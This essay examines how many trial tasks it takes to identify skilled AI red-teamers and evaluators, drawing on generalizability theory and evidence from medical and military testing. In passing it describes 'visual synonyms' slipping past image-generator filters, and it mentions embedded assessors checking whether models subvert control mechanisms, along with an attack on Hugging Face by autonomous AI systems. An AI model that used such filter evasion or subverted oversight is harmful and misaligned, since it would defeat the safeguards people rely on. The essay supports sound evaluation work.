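# How Quickly Skilled AI Red-Teamers and Evaluators Can Be Identified

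## What red-teamers and evaluators do, and what counts as skill

AI red-teamers try to make an AI system fail so that its developers can study or fix the failure. The US military used the term "red team" as early as the 1960s for people who modelled how the Soviet Union would behave. In computer security, it means people who think through a system's weak points as an attacker would. "Evaluator" is a broader term that covers red-teamers, raters, who score or compare what AI systems produce, and auditors, who check whether a developer's claims about a whole model are true.

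### The work

A company about to release an image generator wants to know whether users can get sexual images out of it despite its filters. A red-teamer types requests, checks the results, rewords the requests and tries again. Red-teamers testing OpenAI's DALL-E found that "visual synonyms", innocent words for things that look similar to the forbidden content, got past the filters. OpenAI strengthened the filters before release, according to Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*. The red-teamer also records the prompt, the output, the type of harm, how serious it is and why. The usual score for this work is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the targeted failure.

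Red-teaming exercises vary so much that knowing someone has "done red-teaming" tells you rather little about what they can do. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, of which 38 relied on people and 190 on automated attackers. Some organisers told participants little more than to "make the AI behave badly", while others gave them a named risk with its own list of subcategories. Engagements ran from thirty minutes to two weeks, and the expertise organisers asked for ranged from none to a professional licence.

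A rater might compare two programs that an AI model has written for the same job and mark the better one. The developer then trains the model on many such preferences. But the rater may not be able to tell from reading the programs whether either will run. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives this example and also lists limited attention, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots as reasons why raters err. The agenda assumes that each output has a true quality, even when nobody can discern it at the time. A rater's skill then depends on how closely their judgments match that quality, which is hard to grade when the quality is unknown.

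In one audit, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed a risk report from the AI developer Anthropic. Part of the report argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from the model Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker one, automating research and development. The argument relied on a survey about how people used the model. METR's reviewers noticed that Anthropic's summary had counted a missing answer as a negative one, and they thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to support a strong conclusion. They judged the report's own evidence inadequate but agreed with its conclusion, mostly because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. Spotting the miscounted answer takes care, and agreeing with a conclusion while rejecting the argument for it takes judgement, which attack success rates don't measure.

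### Who does it in 2026

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, a 2024 survey by Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, sorted red teams into handpicked subject experts, crowds from online work platforms or live events, and language models set to attack other models, a classification that still fits. Gig workers on platforms such as MTurk and Prolific take red-teaming tasks at a fixed rate per task, often with little expertise at the start, according to *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025). Other people enter public competitions for prizes or bounties. The interviewees in *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of how organisations run red-teaming, included in-house and outsourced red-teamers, ordinary engineers, product managers and university researchers.

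The newest group is the embedded assessors, staff of outside organisations who work inside an AI company. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR and named SecureBio and Accenture as further evaluators. The team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

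Their assignments are large. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research commits six people for four months to finding out whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the mechanisms meant to keep them aligned or under control. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI plans for METR to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), including failures that OpenAI's own tests missed, and for Goodfire to analyse the models' internal workings. A team from Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's tests for deception and manipulation in its models.

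Most of the public argument about these schemes concerns access. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics told NPR that the assessors at OpenAI have very narrow remits and cannot read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet. Access surely matters, but METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI have six people each, so it also matters a good deal who those people are. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, similarly said that the evaluators' expertise and the repeatability of their tests count alongside access.

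### How organisations choose them

The most common way to choose red-teamers is to read their CVs. Under OpenAI's 2024 guidance, the organiser first decides which risks to test and then looks for people who know those fields. Ahmad and colleagues also consider languages, location, age, gender and education, to broaden what the group as a whole can cover. This is a sensible way to make sure the team includes a chemist, but it doesn't help the organiser choose between two chemists, one of whom may be far better at getting a model to misbehave. A strong technical CV is also little evidence of the other skills the job requires. Most red-teamers employed by companies have limited proficiency in linguistic, cultural, historical, legal or ethical matters, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025).

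Some organisers ask for more than a CV. Anthropic invited 405 red-teamers to test the filters described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which screen a model's inputs and outputs. Most came through an application form, and an AI model graded their answers for effort, skill and ethics. Forms are easy to grade at that scale, but they give only indirect evidence that someone can break a model. Prize competitions test this more directly, because entrants attack a real system and the organiser can rank them by results.

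METR relies heavily on samples of work. According to its *Careers* page, candidates usually go through some combination of a code screen, take-home tests, technical and behavioural interviews, and an in-person trial of about two days. An older advertisement for a research assistant described a first task that often took less than an hour, then one to three work tests and one or two interviews, and finally a trial period of a few weeks. The longer tests demand much more of both the employer and the candidate, so the obvious question is how much more they reveal.

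AI companies mostly rely on the outside organisation's own hiring to select embedded assessors. Anthropic states that evaluators need expertise and independence. Under the terms published in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must approve each embedded staff member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems, but the terms don't include a test of skill.

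Testing whether these selection methods pick the right people would mean recording candidates' scores at selection and later comparing them with the quality of the work those people did. Neither METR's careers page nor Transluce's published terms include such a comparison, though organisations may have made one privately or published it elsewhere. Such comparisons are probably rare because they need an agreed measure of good work, and *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* reports no consensus on how to assess red-teaming. *Human Expertise for AI Red-Teaming and Scalable Evaluation* (Qian, Chandhiramowuli and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop whose aims included finding methods to align automated red-teaming with human expertise, which requires first identifying the best experts.

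### What a score means

Two hypothetical candidates for a red-teaming job, Ana and Ben, each make ten attempts to get a forbidden answer out of the same model. Ana succeeds three times and Ben once.

Those numbers are their performance, meaning the scores they got on particular tasks, which depend on skill, luck and the difficulty of the tasks. Skill is the stable tendency to do better than others. Employers can't observe it directly, so they have to estimate it from performance over many tasks. If Ana and Ben were equally skilled and each succeeded on one attempt in five over the long run, they would still finish at least two successes apart in about 39 percent of ten-attempt trials, assuming the attempts are independent. An employer who hires Ana on this evidence may therefore be choosing her because she was luckier.

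The three-to-one score is compatible with equal skill, but also with a large difference. If Ana's long-run success rate were 30 percent and Ben's 10 percent, any employer would care about the difference. Yet in a new round of ten attempts each, Ben would tie or beat her about one time in five.

The set-up of a trial affects the score, as luck does. Feffer and colleagues tested this with AI attackers instead of people, keeping the attacking model and its method fixed and changing only the written instructions. They made 45 versions from five templates that real organisations had given to human red-teamers. Across 22,500 attacks on five target models, the instructions made a clear difference. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples of harm, and less often when they spelled out definitions of harm. They also succeeded more often when the description of the risk was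 very broad or very specific than when it was in between. It is unclear how far people would respond in the same way, since they can ignore a bad brief. Even so, an employer who gives Ana and Ben different instructions should not compare their scores.

Now suppose the employer fixes these problems by giving both candidates the same instructions and many attempts. Ana scores higher, and does so again the following week. The trial now has high reliability, meaning that the differences between people's scores would largely recur on a new set of similar tasks. Reliability ranges from 0, where none of the difference would recur, to 1, where all of it would.

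Even a reliable trial may lack validity, the extent to which its score predicts performance in the job. If the job is to find out whether a model will help somebody make a chemical weapon, but the forbidden answers in the trial were all rude jokes, the employer has only learned who is better at extracting rude jokes. More attempts improve reliability, but they can't fix a trial that uses the wrong task.

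Counting successes can be a misleading way to judge red-teamers' skill. In the exercises covered by their 2024 survey, Feffer and colleagues found that participants with little time tended to return to whichever kind of harm was easy to produce, so harder risks may have gone completely untested. Repeating easy harms is a rational way to get a high count. If Ana has three successes and Ben has one, Ana would rank higher in a trial that only counts successes, even if hers are three versions of a trick the developer already knew about and his is a flaw nobody had seen before.

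### Why a wrong choice is costly

A developer can't identify a poor red-teamer just from a report of no serious failures, because an excellent red-teamer would submit the same report after testing a safe system. A company can identify a poor salesperson more easily, from the sales figures.

Suppose half of all new systems have a serious flaw, and that a strong evaluator finds such a flaw 80 percent of the time and a weak one 20 percent. If the strong evaluator reports nothing, the chance that the system is flawed falls from 50 percent to about 17 percent, but if the weak one reports nothing, it falls only to about 44 percent. A developer who mistakes the weak evaluator for the strong one will therefore release a system believing the risk is about 17 percent when it is about 44 percent. Han and E warn of this sort of overconfidence when organisations scale up shallow testing in *Statement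 of Interest*, a short position paper from 2026.

A report that finds no problems can have causes other than weak evaluators, which makes weak evaluators even harder to notice. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught recent incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous systems, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. If so, even an outstanding evaluator with access only to the finished model would have found nothing. Outsiders also often cannot check evaluators' work. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that the assessors had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. Much of that evidence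 had several plausible readings. The public has to take the assessors' judgement largely on trust, so someone needs to have checked beforehand that their judgement is good.

Individual red-teamers differ widely in how often they succeed, so a trial could help identify the better ones. How long must it be before its results reflect skill more than luck? An hour of attempts may be enough to rule out the weakest candidates but far too short to rank the good ones. And is a person who is good at getting past an image filter also good at finding security holes, or at checking a company's argument that its model is safe? If skill carries over in this way, a testing institute can try people once and assign them wherever it needs them; otherwise it will have to run and pay for a separate trial for each kind of work.

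## How much a short trial can measure

An employer gives Ana, Ben and a dozen other candidates the same red-teaming tasks and averages each person's scores. The employer wants to know how many tasks it takes before differences between the averages reflect skill more than luck. Schools, armies and medical boards face the same problem when they judge people from a few hours of work.

Their usual tool is generalizability theory, a statistical method that splits the differences between scores into parts due to people, tasks, judges and combinations of these. Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set it out in a 1972 book, *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*, and Richard Shavelson and Noreen Webb wrote a shorter guide in 1991. *Performance Assessments From the Perspective of Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 2000) applies it to tests that have people carry out real tasks, as a red-teaming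 trial would.

### The parts of a score

Start with the average score that all candidates would get over all the tasks the employer might have set. Ana's score on one task can differ from that average because she is better than other people in general (the person effect) or because the task is easier than most (the task effect). Whatever remains is partly a person-by-task interaction, meaning that this task happens to suit Ana, and partly plain luck. If each candidate tries each task only once, nobody can tell the interaction from the luck, so the theory lumps them together:

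score = overall average + person effect + task effect + (person-by-task interaction and error)

The person effect is the skill the employer is looking for. Researchers find out how much each part varies, which is called its variance component, by giving a group of people the same tasks. Most of the variation lies between people if the same few come top every time, and is interaction and luck if a different person comes top on each task.

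Now average Ana's scores over n tasks. Her person effect is the same in every task, so averaging leaves it alone. The leftovers push her score up on some tasks and down on others, and the variance of their average is only 1/n of the variance on a single task. The task effects drop out of any comparison between candidates, because everybody did the same tasks. Reliability, the share of the differences that would recur, is therefore:

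reliability = var(person) / [var(person) + var(person-by-task and error) / n]

Test-makers had a formula for this long before generalizability theory, the Spearman–Brown formula, and it turns out to be the same thing. Let r be the reliability of a single task, and choose units so that the two variances in the formula add up to 1. The person variance is then r and the leftover variance is 1 − r. Put those into the formula, multiply top and bottom by n, and the result is Spearman–Brown:

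reliability of n tasks = n × r / [1 + (n − 1) × r]

In an invented trial where one task has a reliability of 0.15, five tasks have a combined reliability of 0.47 and ten have 0.64. Reaching 0.80 takes 23 tasks, and reaching 0.90 takes 51. Testing specialists often treat 0.80 as the minimum, according to *Assessing professional competence* (van der Vleuten and Schuwirth, 2005). Each of the first few tasks adds much more reliability than each later one. Skill starts to outweigh luck when reliability passes 0.50, which happens here at the sixth task.

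Attempts that count only as success or failure can be worth much less than that. In another invented example, candidates' long-run success rates average 20 percent, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A single attempt has a reliability of only about 0.06. Ten attempts, the number Ana and Ben each made, raise it to 0.40, so the differences in such a trial are still mostly luck. Reaching 0.80 would take 60 attempts. An employer who also scores how serious each failure is, or how far a candidate got, can probably learn more from each attempt.

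### Ranking people or passing them

Comparing candidates with one another is easier than deciding whether each is good enough. Brennan illustrates the difference with a science assessment that California ran in 1989–90. Pupils spent about 15 minutes at each of five stations. At one they worked out which materials conduct electricity, and at another they tested lake water to find out why the fish were dying. Three judges scored every answer from 0 to 4.

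The largest variance component was the person-by-task interaction, at 0.493. The component for persons was 0.298 and for tasks 0.092, and the unexplained remainder was 0.148. With ten tasks and one judge, the reliability is 0.82 for ranking pupils and 0.80 for judging them against a fixed standard. The second figure is slightly lower because task difficulty affects who meets the standard. If the ten tasks happen to be easy, too many pupils pass, although the ranking is unaffected.

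The gap is small here because the stations were about equally hard. It could be much larger in red-teaming, where target models may range from ones almost anyone can break to ones almost no one can. An employer choosing the best three of twenty applicants can ignore the gap as long as they all attack the same targets, but a testing institute has to account for it when certifying people as competent year after year on changing models.

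Even the California tasks leave a wide range of scores around a pass mark in doubt. Brennan's calculation assumes a pass mark of 2 on a four-point scale, with one judge scoring eight tasks, which take two hours. Examiners can then be 95 percent confident in passing a pupil only if the pupil averages at least 2.6, and equally confident in failing a pupil only if the average is 1.4 or lower.

### Why more judges help less than more tasks

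Somebody has to decide how good each piece of work is, and judges differ. A judge who is harsh to everyone doesn't affect the ranking, but one who happens to like Ana's style does. Adding this to the formula gives:

reliability = var(person) / [var(person) + var(person-by-task) / tasks + var(person-by-judge) / judges + var(remainder) / (tasks × judges)]

Adding judges shrinks the error terms that are divided by the number of judges, but not the person-by-task term, which is usually the largest. In the California data, five tasks with one judge have a reliability of 0.70. Adding two more judges to every task raises it only to 0.73, and an infinite number of judges would raise it to 0.75. Adding five more tasks instead, still with one judge, raises it to 0.82 and takes ten scorings rather than the fifteen needed for five tasks with three judges.

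Agreement between judges can make a short trial seem much more reliable than it is. By Brennan's formula, two judges' scores for the same California task would have a correlation of about 0.84, yet a single task scored by a single judge has a reliability of only 0.32 as a measure of the pupil. The judges agree about one piece of work, but they can't tell from it whether the pupil would do as well on the next.

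The "one judge is enough" rule may hold less well for red-teaming than it did for school science. Brennan credits the small judge effects in modern tests to clear scoring guides and training, and notes that judges agree less when each person hands in a different product, as with portfolios. Red-teamers hand in different products almost by definition. If one finds a way to extract a dangerous recipe and another finds that the model flatters delusional users, two experienced judges could easily disagree about which is worse. So the advice to add tasks rather than judges holds only once the organiser has a scoring guide that judges can apply consistently.

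Organisers can also have an AI model do the scoring, as Anthropic did with its application forms. This introduces new sources of error, because the score may depend on the model, the wording of its instructions and the particular run. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on AI models that score language learners' answers, uses generalizability theory to separate these sources. An organiser who plans to use only one model can treat its scoring tendencies as part of what the test measures, which raises the calculated reliability but doesn't improve the model's judgement. For example, if the model scores long reports too highly, the trial will consistently favour people who write them.

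### What studies of schools and the military found

The 0.15 in the invented trial is realistic. Shavelson, Gao and Baxter (1993), in *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments*, estimated the reliability of a single task in five groups, three in schools and two in the armed forces. The pupils did practical work, such as testing which paper towel absorbs the most water or using batteries and bulbs to work out what was in a sealed box. The sailors read gauges, operated equipment and dealt with casualties in a ship's engine room, while retired non-commissioned officers marked each step right or wrong. The Marine riflemen's tasks ranged from resuscitating a casualty to setting up a helicopter landing zone.

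| Group | People | Tasks | Share of variation from person-by-task interaction | Reliability of one task | Tasks needed for about 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School science | 50 | 2 | 82% | 0.15 | 23 |
| School mathematics | 105 | 3 | 49% | 0.21 | 15 |
| California science assessment | 120 | 5 | 48% | 0.32 | 8 |
| Navy machinist's mates | 26 | 11 | 60% | 0.19 | 17 |
| Marine riflemen | 150 | 35 | 55% | 0.12 | 35 |

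In all five, the largest source of error was that different people did well on different tasks, and judges contributed almost nothing to the error. The individual figures are rough, especially the one for school science, which was estimated from only two tasks. The Marine figure also looks slightly off, since Spearman–Brown gives about 29 tasks from a one-task reliability of 0.12. Still, the figures are strikingly close for settings as different as an engine room and a sixth-grade classroom.

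By the same formula, skill would outweigh luck after three to eight tasks in these groups. Reaching a reliability of 0.80 takes much longer. Shavelson and colleagues estimated that it would take two and a half hours on the California assessment, which uses 15-minute tasks. If a serious red-teaming task takes an hour and has a reliability of 0.15, reaching 0.80 would take about three working days per candidate.

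That is longer than the two-day in-person trial that METR describes on its careers page. Sixteen one-hour tasks of this kind would give about 0.74, which is respectable. A two-day trial built around a single project is harder to assess. The project surely reveals more than a single one-hour task does, but with only one project, a candidate may be lucky or unlucky in its subject.

Better-designed tasks seem unlikely to fix this. Some defenders of practical testing argued that the domain was too broad or the tasks not similar enough. Shavelson and colleagues replied that the California tasks followed the state's science curriculum, and that pupils' results varied a lot even between six sealed boxes that were nearly the same puzzle. The sealed-box results are the most convincing part of that reply. Making the tasks more alike could also make them less representative of the subject.

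Scores also depended on the method of testing. In the same research, 186 pupils completed two of the science tasks in four ways: doing the experiment while an expert watched, writing it up in a notebook, working through a computer simulation and answering short written questions. The average correlation between two methods was only 0.42. Notebook scores matched the expert's observations well, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.71 on the two tasks, but scores from simulations and written questions matched them much less closely. An employer who asks candidates to describe how they would attack a model would probably rank them differently from one who reads the logs of their actual attacks.

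### What medical examinations found

Medicine has tested this more thoroughly than any other profession. In an objective structured clinical examination, or OSCE, candidates move between stations, each with a different simulated patient or problem. Van der Vleuten and Schuwirth report a reliability of 0.54 after one hour, 0.69 after two, 0.82 after four and 0.90 after eight. These figures follow the Spearman–Brown formula almost exactly.

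The main reason it takes so long is case specificity, meaning that a doctor who does well on one case often does no better than average on the next. In one intensive-care examination in Australia and New Zealand, candidates near the end of their specialist training assess two real patients, and a pair of examiners scores each assessment. *The reliability of the College of Intensive Care Medicine of Australia and New Zealand "Hot Case" examination* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.30 between a candidate's two cases over 296 attempts. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of the two cases has a reliability of about 0.46, so a second pair of patients could easily have put the candidates in a different order.

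The same college's oral examination is somewhat more reliable. *The CICM second part viva reliability coefficient* (Bihari, Allen and colleagues, 2026) discusses an analysis of 2,774 station scores by Hoffman and colleagues, which found a reliability of 0.61 and attributed 51.5 percent of the variation to case specificity. Bihari and colleagues question how to interpret the coefficient but agree that the remedy is to test candidates on more cases instead of refining the scoring guides.

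Van der Vleuten and Schuwirth conclude that an examination's reliability depends on how many different cases and examiners each candidate meets, rather than on how standardised it is. This surprised many examiners, because medical schools had adopted the OSCE for being standardised and objective and assumed this was why it was reliable. Old-fashioned oral examinations based on patient cases reached a reliability of 0.50 in an hour, nearly the same as the OSCE. The comparison uses only one study for each format, and the studies had different designs, so small differences between formats mean little. The result is still encouraging for red-teaming, because a loosely structured trial, in which people attack real systems as they see fit, need not be less reliable than a rigid one as long as it is varied enough.

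Organisers can fit more cases into the same time by making each one shorter, but only up to a point. *Objective Structured Clinical Examinations (OSCEs), psychiatry and the Clinical assessment of Skills and Competencies* (2011) describes an examination for surgeons that passed a reliability of 0.80 in three hours by using 38 stations of about four and a half minutes each, and an alternative with eight longer stations that takes four hours. Four and a half minutes is enough to see whether somebody can tie a knot, but it's hard to think of an interesting red-teaming task that short.

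Scoring several parts of each task separately may work better. *How specific is case specificity?* (Norman, Bordage and colleagues, 2006) analysed examinations taken by 6,342 graduating medical students in Canada, each with about 35 written cases followed by questions on key decisions. About 80 percent of the error came from differences between questions within a case, and rather little from differences between cases. For a fixed amount of time, two or three questions per case worked best, though reliability only ranged from 0.54 to 0.58. *Generalizability Analyses of NBDE Part II*, on 1,535 candidates for the US dental boards, found that using more cases with fewer questions each might help more than adding questions to each case. The two results are compatible if it is worth scoring a couple of parts of each task separately, but not a dozen.

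Real examinations are often less reliable than the arithmetic predicts. *A Systematic Review of the Reliability of Objective Structured Clinical Examination Scores* (Brannick, Erol-Korkmaz and Prewett, 2011) pooled 188 estimates from 39 studies and found an average reliability of 0.66 across stations. Communication skills were less reliable across stations than clinical skills, which is a little worrying for any trial meant to measure how well red-teamers explain their findings.

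The reliability of a small examination can vary widely from year to year. *Evaluation of the objective structured clinical examination in the assessment of nuclear medicine residency training* (2026) reports that a programme testing its residents at a handful of stations each year got reliabilities of 0.66, 0.76, 0.57, 0.28, 0.05 and 0.69 between 2019 and 2024. The stations were easy, with average scores above 80 percent, which left the best residents little room to stand out. A red-teaming trial against a weak model would have the same flaw, and one against a model that nobody can break would separate candidates even less.

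### One domain or several

A red-teamer may be good at breaking AI systems in general and also especially good in one domain, such as getting past image filters. So far we have treated these as a single skill. For the invented trial with a one-task reliability of 0.15, we now assume that 0.10 comes from general skill and 0.05 from skill in the particular domain. The other 0.85 is person-by-task interaction and luck.

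Suppose an employer sets 24 tasks, all on image filters. Averaging shrinks the 0.85 to about 0.035, but the 0.10 for general skill and the 0.05 for image-filter skill don't shrink, because both skills help on every task. As a measure of how good people are with image filters, the trial has a reliability of 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.035), or 0.81. As a measure of general skill, its reliability is only 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.05 + 0.035), or 0.54, because image-filter skill doesn't carry over to other domains and its 0.05 counts as error.

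Suppose the employer spreads the same 24 tasks over six domains, with four in each. Differences in domain skill now partly average out. Their variance falls from 0.05 to about 0.008, and the reliability for general skill rises to 0.70. A trial with only image-filter tasks could not exceed a reliability of 0.10 / 0.15, or 0.67, however many tasks it included.

An employer filling a post that only involves image filters should keep all 24 tasks in that domain, because the average score from the mixed trial would have a reliability of only about 0.54 there. The mixed trial is clearly better for a testing institute that moves people between projects, and it takes no more testing time. The 0.05 for the domain part is only a placeholder, and its real size among red-teamers would have to be measured.

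*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) measured something very similar in AI systems. It applied generalizability theory to almost 30,000 runs in which 54 AI models attempted tasks from nine benchmarks, in areas including web browsing, programming and customer service. The projected reliability of ranking the models on varied tasks of this sort was about 0.44 when all the test tasks came from one benchmark, and 0.75 when the same number of tasks was spread over all nine.

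Adding more of the same tasks helped very little. Each model works through a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and turns its output into actions, and most of the benchmarks used only two or three scaffolds. Some models perform better with particular scaffolds, and extra tasks can't average that out. Hardy and colleagues calculated that unlimited extra tasks would raise the reliability of any one benchmark's model ranking by at most about 0.10. For Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, reliability would rise from 0.148 to 0.153. The tools and instructions an employer gives people are similar to scaffolds, so a trial that uses one attack tool throughout may partly measure who already knew that tool.

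Reliability also depended on what was being ranked. In the same data, combinations of a model and its scaffold had reliabilities between 0.94 and 0.99 within each benchmark, while reliabilities for models considered separately from their scaffolds ranged from 0.15 to 0.84. Anyone who quotes a trial's reliability should therefore say what was being ranked.

With few candidates, it may be impossible to tell how reliable a trial is. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) ranked six AI models on safety, using four benchmarks and four scaffolds. The estimated reliability of the ranking was 0.25, with a 95 percent interval from 0 to 0.88, so the ranking could be anything from useless to very reliable. The largest source of variation was that different models did well on different benchmarks. An organiser who pilots a red-teaming trial on six people would probably get a similarly vague estimate, however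 many tasks each person does.

### Where the arithmetic breaks down

The formulas treat the tasks in a trial as a random sample of all the tasks the employer cares about. In *Generalizability Theory* (1992), Brennan leaves it to the investigator to define that wider set, but employers rarely do. They tend to choose tasks that are quick to score and safe to show to outsiders, such as attacking old models with well-known weaknesses. A reliability of 0.80 then applies only to similar tasks. Organisers can raise the reliability further by making the tasks nearly identical, but Brennan warns against this because narrowing the trial makes it less valid.

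Reliability also depends on who takes part. In one analysis, Shavelson and colleagues found a one-task reliability of 0.04, partly because the 26 pupils were alike and mostly scored high. Shortlisting also leaves employers with a group of similar candidates. If a CV screen removed half of the variance in skill from the invented trial, the employer would need about 45 tasks instead of 23 to reach 0.80, even with tasks of the same quality, because the remaining candidates would be harder to tell apart.

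Another assumption is that luck on one attempt is independent of luck on the next. Red-teaming routinely violates this, since ten successes with the same trick are closer to one observation than to ten. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) restate the standard advice to treat questions that share a case as a single unit. An organiser could likewise count each distinct method once, or change the target after every success.

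A one-day trial can't show whether someone who does well on a task would do as well on it another day. Shavelson and colleagues had 26 pupils do two science tasks in May and again in October. The largest part of the variation, 59 percent, came from pupils who did better on one task in May and on the other in October. Most studies test people only once, so they can't separate this from a lasting talent for certain tasks. Cronbach and three colleagues raised this objection in 1997, and *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments* (1999), a follow-up to the 1993 work, addresses it. Using more tasks is still the remedy for either kind of variation. But if Ben does very well on the image-filter task and badly on everything else, an employer shouldn't conclude that he has a talent for image filters, because he may just have been doing unusually well during that hour.

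Candidates can now also hand the task to an AI. Peh and colleagues studied tests of how well people work with an AI assistant. They define the "AI floor" as the success rate of someone who simply submits the assistant's output. If the floor is c and a candidate's chance of success is P, the task gives only a fraction 1 − c/P of the information it would otherwise give about that person. If the AI alone succeeds 30 percent of the time and the candidate 60 percent, the task gives half as much information, so the employer needs about twice as many tasks. Peh and colleagues recommend running the AI alone on every task beforehand. This seems essential for red-teaming trials, since automated attackers are common and a candidate could use one.

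Learning causes the largest errors, because the formulas assume that skill stays constant during the trial. Suppose Ana breaks 40 percent of her targets throughout, while Ben, who is new to this, starts at 20 percent and climbs steadily to 60. Their averages are the same, although Ben is clearly better by the last day. Ana would have won a trial half as long, so the extra tasks changed the result when they should only have made it more precise.

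Learning during the trial distorts a ranking mainly when candidates learn at different speeds. If they all learned at the same speed and did the tasks in the same order, the later tasks would look easier but the ranking would change little. Differences in speed are likely to be large when some candidates have red-teamed for years and others are chemists who have never tried it. A practice period helps. Scoring only the second half also helps, but it lowers reliability from 0.81 with 24 of the invented tasks to 0.68 with 12. An employer who plans to keep people for years may care more about how fast they improve, and should then compare each candidate's early and late scores. This takes even more tasks because both halves are noisy.

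## How often a short trial picks the right people

Two hundred people apply for 20 red-teaming jobs, and the employer hires the 20 with the highest trial scores. In the hypothetical trial from the last section, where a single task has a reliability of 0.15, the combined reliability is 0.47 with five tasks and 0.81 with 24. The employer can't tell from either figure how good the 20 hires will be, or how many better applicants it rejected.

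### How good the chosen group is

Selection intensity is the average score of the people picked, measured in standard deviations above the average of all candidates. If scores are normally distributed, it equals the height of the standard normal curve at the cut-off divided by the share of people picked. For the top 10 percent, that is 0.1755 / 0.10, or 1.755.

The skill of those picked is less extreme than their scores, because some of them were lucky. Let skill have a standard deviation of 1. By the definition of reliability, scores then have a standard deviation of 1/√reliability, so the people picked score, on average, intensity/√reliability above the average of all candidates. On average, only a fraction of that lead equal to the reliability is skill. Multiplying the two gives:

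average skill of those picked = √reliability × selection intensity

This is a special case of a standard rule in personnel selection, which O'Reilly's *The Naylor-Shine Table for Determining the Increase in Mean Criterion Score* tabulates. A group selected using five tasks averages 1.20 standard deviations above the mean in skill, and one selected using 24 tasks averages 1.58. A perfect trial would reach 1.755, so the first five tasks bring most of the benefit.

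The other 19 tasks may still be worth paying for. *Tests, Decisions and Outcomes*, a teaching text on selection, cites research that one standard deviation in job performance is worth about 40 percent of salary. By that rule, the extra 0.38 standard deviations are worth 15 percent of salary each year. If each task takes an hour, the longer trial takes 190 more hours of candidates' time per person hired, or about a tenth of a working year. It would pay for itself within a year if the rule holds for red-teamers and the trial measures the skill the job needs. If skill on the trial tasks correlated at only 0.7 with job performance, the gains would fall to 0.84 and 1.11 standard deviations.

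### How many of those picked belong there

In 1939 H. C. Taylor and J. T. Russell published tables showing what share of the people picked by a test would be good enough. That share depends on the share of all candidates who are good enough, the share picked, and the correlation between test score and performance. *Taylor-Russell and the Thomas-Owen-Gunst multivariate extension* gives the formula behind the tables, which assumes that scores and performance are normally distributed. Here "good enough" means in the top 10 percent for true skill. The correlation between score and true skill, which is the square root of the test's reliability, is about 0.68 for five tasks and 0.90 for 24.

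| How the employer picks 10 percent | Average skill of those picked | Truly in the top 10 percent | Truly in the top 20 percent | Below average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0 | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| Five tasks | 1.20 | 46% | 67% | 6% |
| 24 tasks | 1.58 | 69% | 91% | under 1% |

About 11 of the 20 people hired after five tasks are not among the best 20, so about 11 of the best 20 are rejected. The employer still does well, because two-thirds of the people hired are in the top fifth and only about one is below average.

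Studies of American doctors have found error rates high enough to matter in practice. *Physician Cost Profiling* (Adams, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2010) estimated that insurers would misclassify 22 percent of doctors when they used cost scores to label the cheapest quarter "lower cost". *Misclassification Risk of Tier-Based Physician Quality Performance Systems* (Adams and Paddock, 2016) estimated the same kind of error in quality-of-care ratings for 23,085 doctors. Across several quality measures and three ways of setting the cut-off, between 55 and 99 percent of positive labels were correct, according to Healthcare Economist's *can we accurately classify physicians as high vs low quality* (2016). The number of mistakes an employer makes therefore depends on where the cut-off is set as well as on how reliable the scores are.

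The number of grades also affects how consistent the results are. *Reproducibility of Hospital Rankings Based on Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* found that hospitals changed category on a second ranking most often when they were sorted into tenths, and least often when the ranking only flagged outliers. A testing institute that sorts red-teamers into ten grades will likewise often change their grades when it retests them.

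Assuming that skill follows a normal curve may be too pessimistic for red-teaming. Imagine that 196 of the 200 applicants break a model on 10 percent of attempts and four exceptional ones on 60 percent. A ten-attempt trial then has a reliability of only about 0.35, because nearly all the applicants are equally skilled. Yet about nine in ten of those who succeed at least five times will be exceptional. *The profile inter-unit reliability* (He, Dahlerus and colleagues, 2019) makes the same point about dialysis clinics, where a measure with a reliability close to zero can still identify extreme performers. If red-teaming talent is concentrated in a few people, a short trial could find them quickly, even if its scores were almost useless for ranking everyone else.

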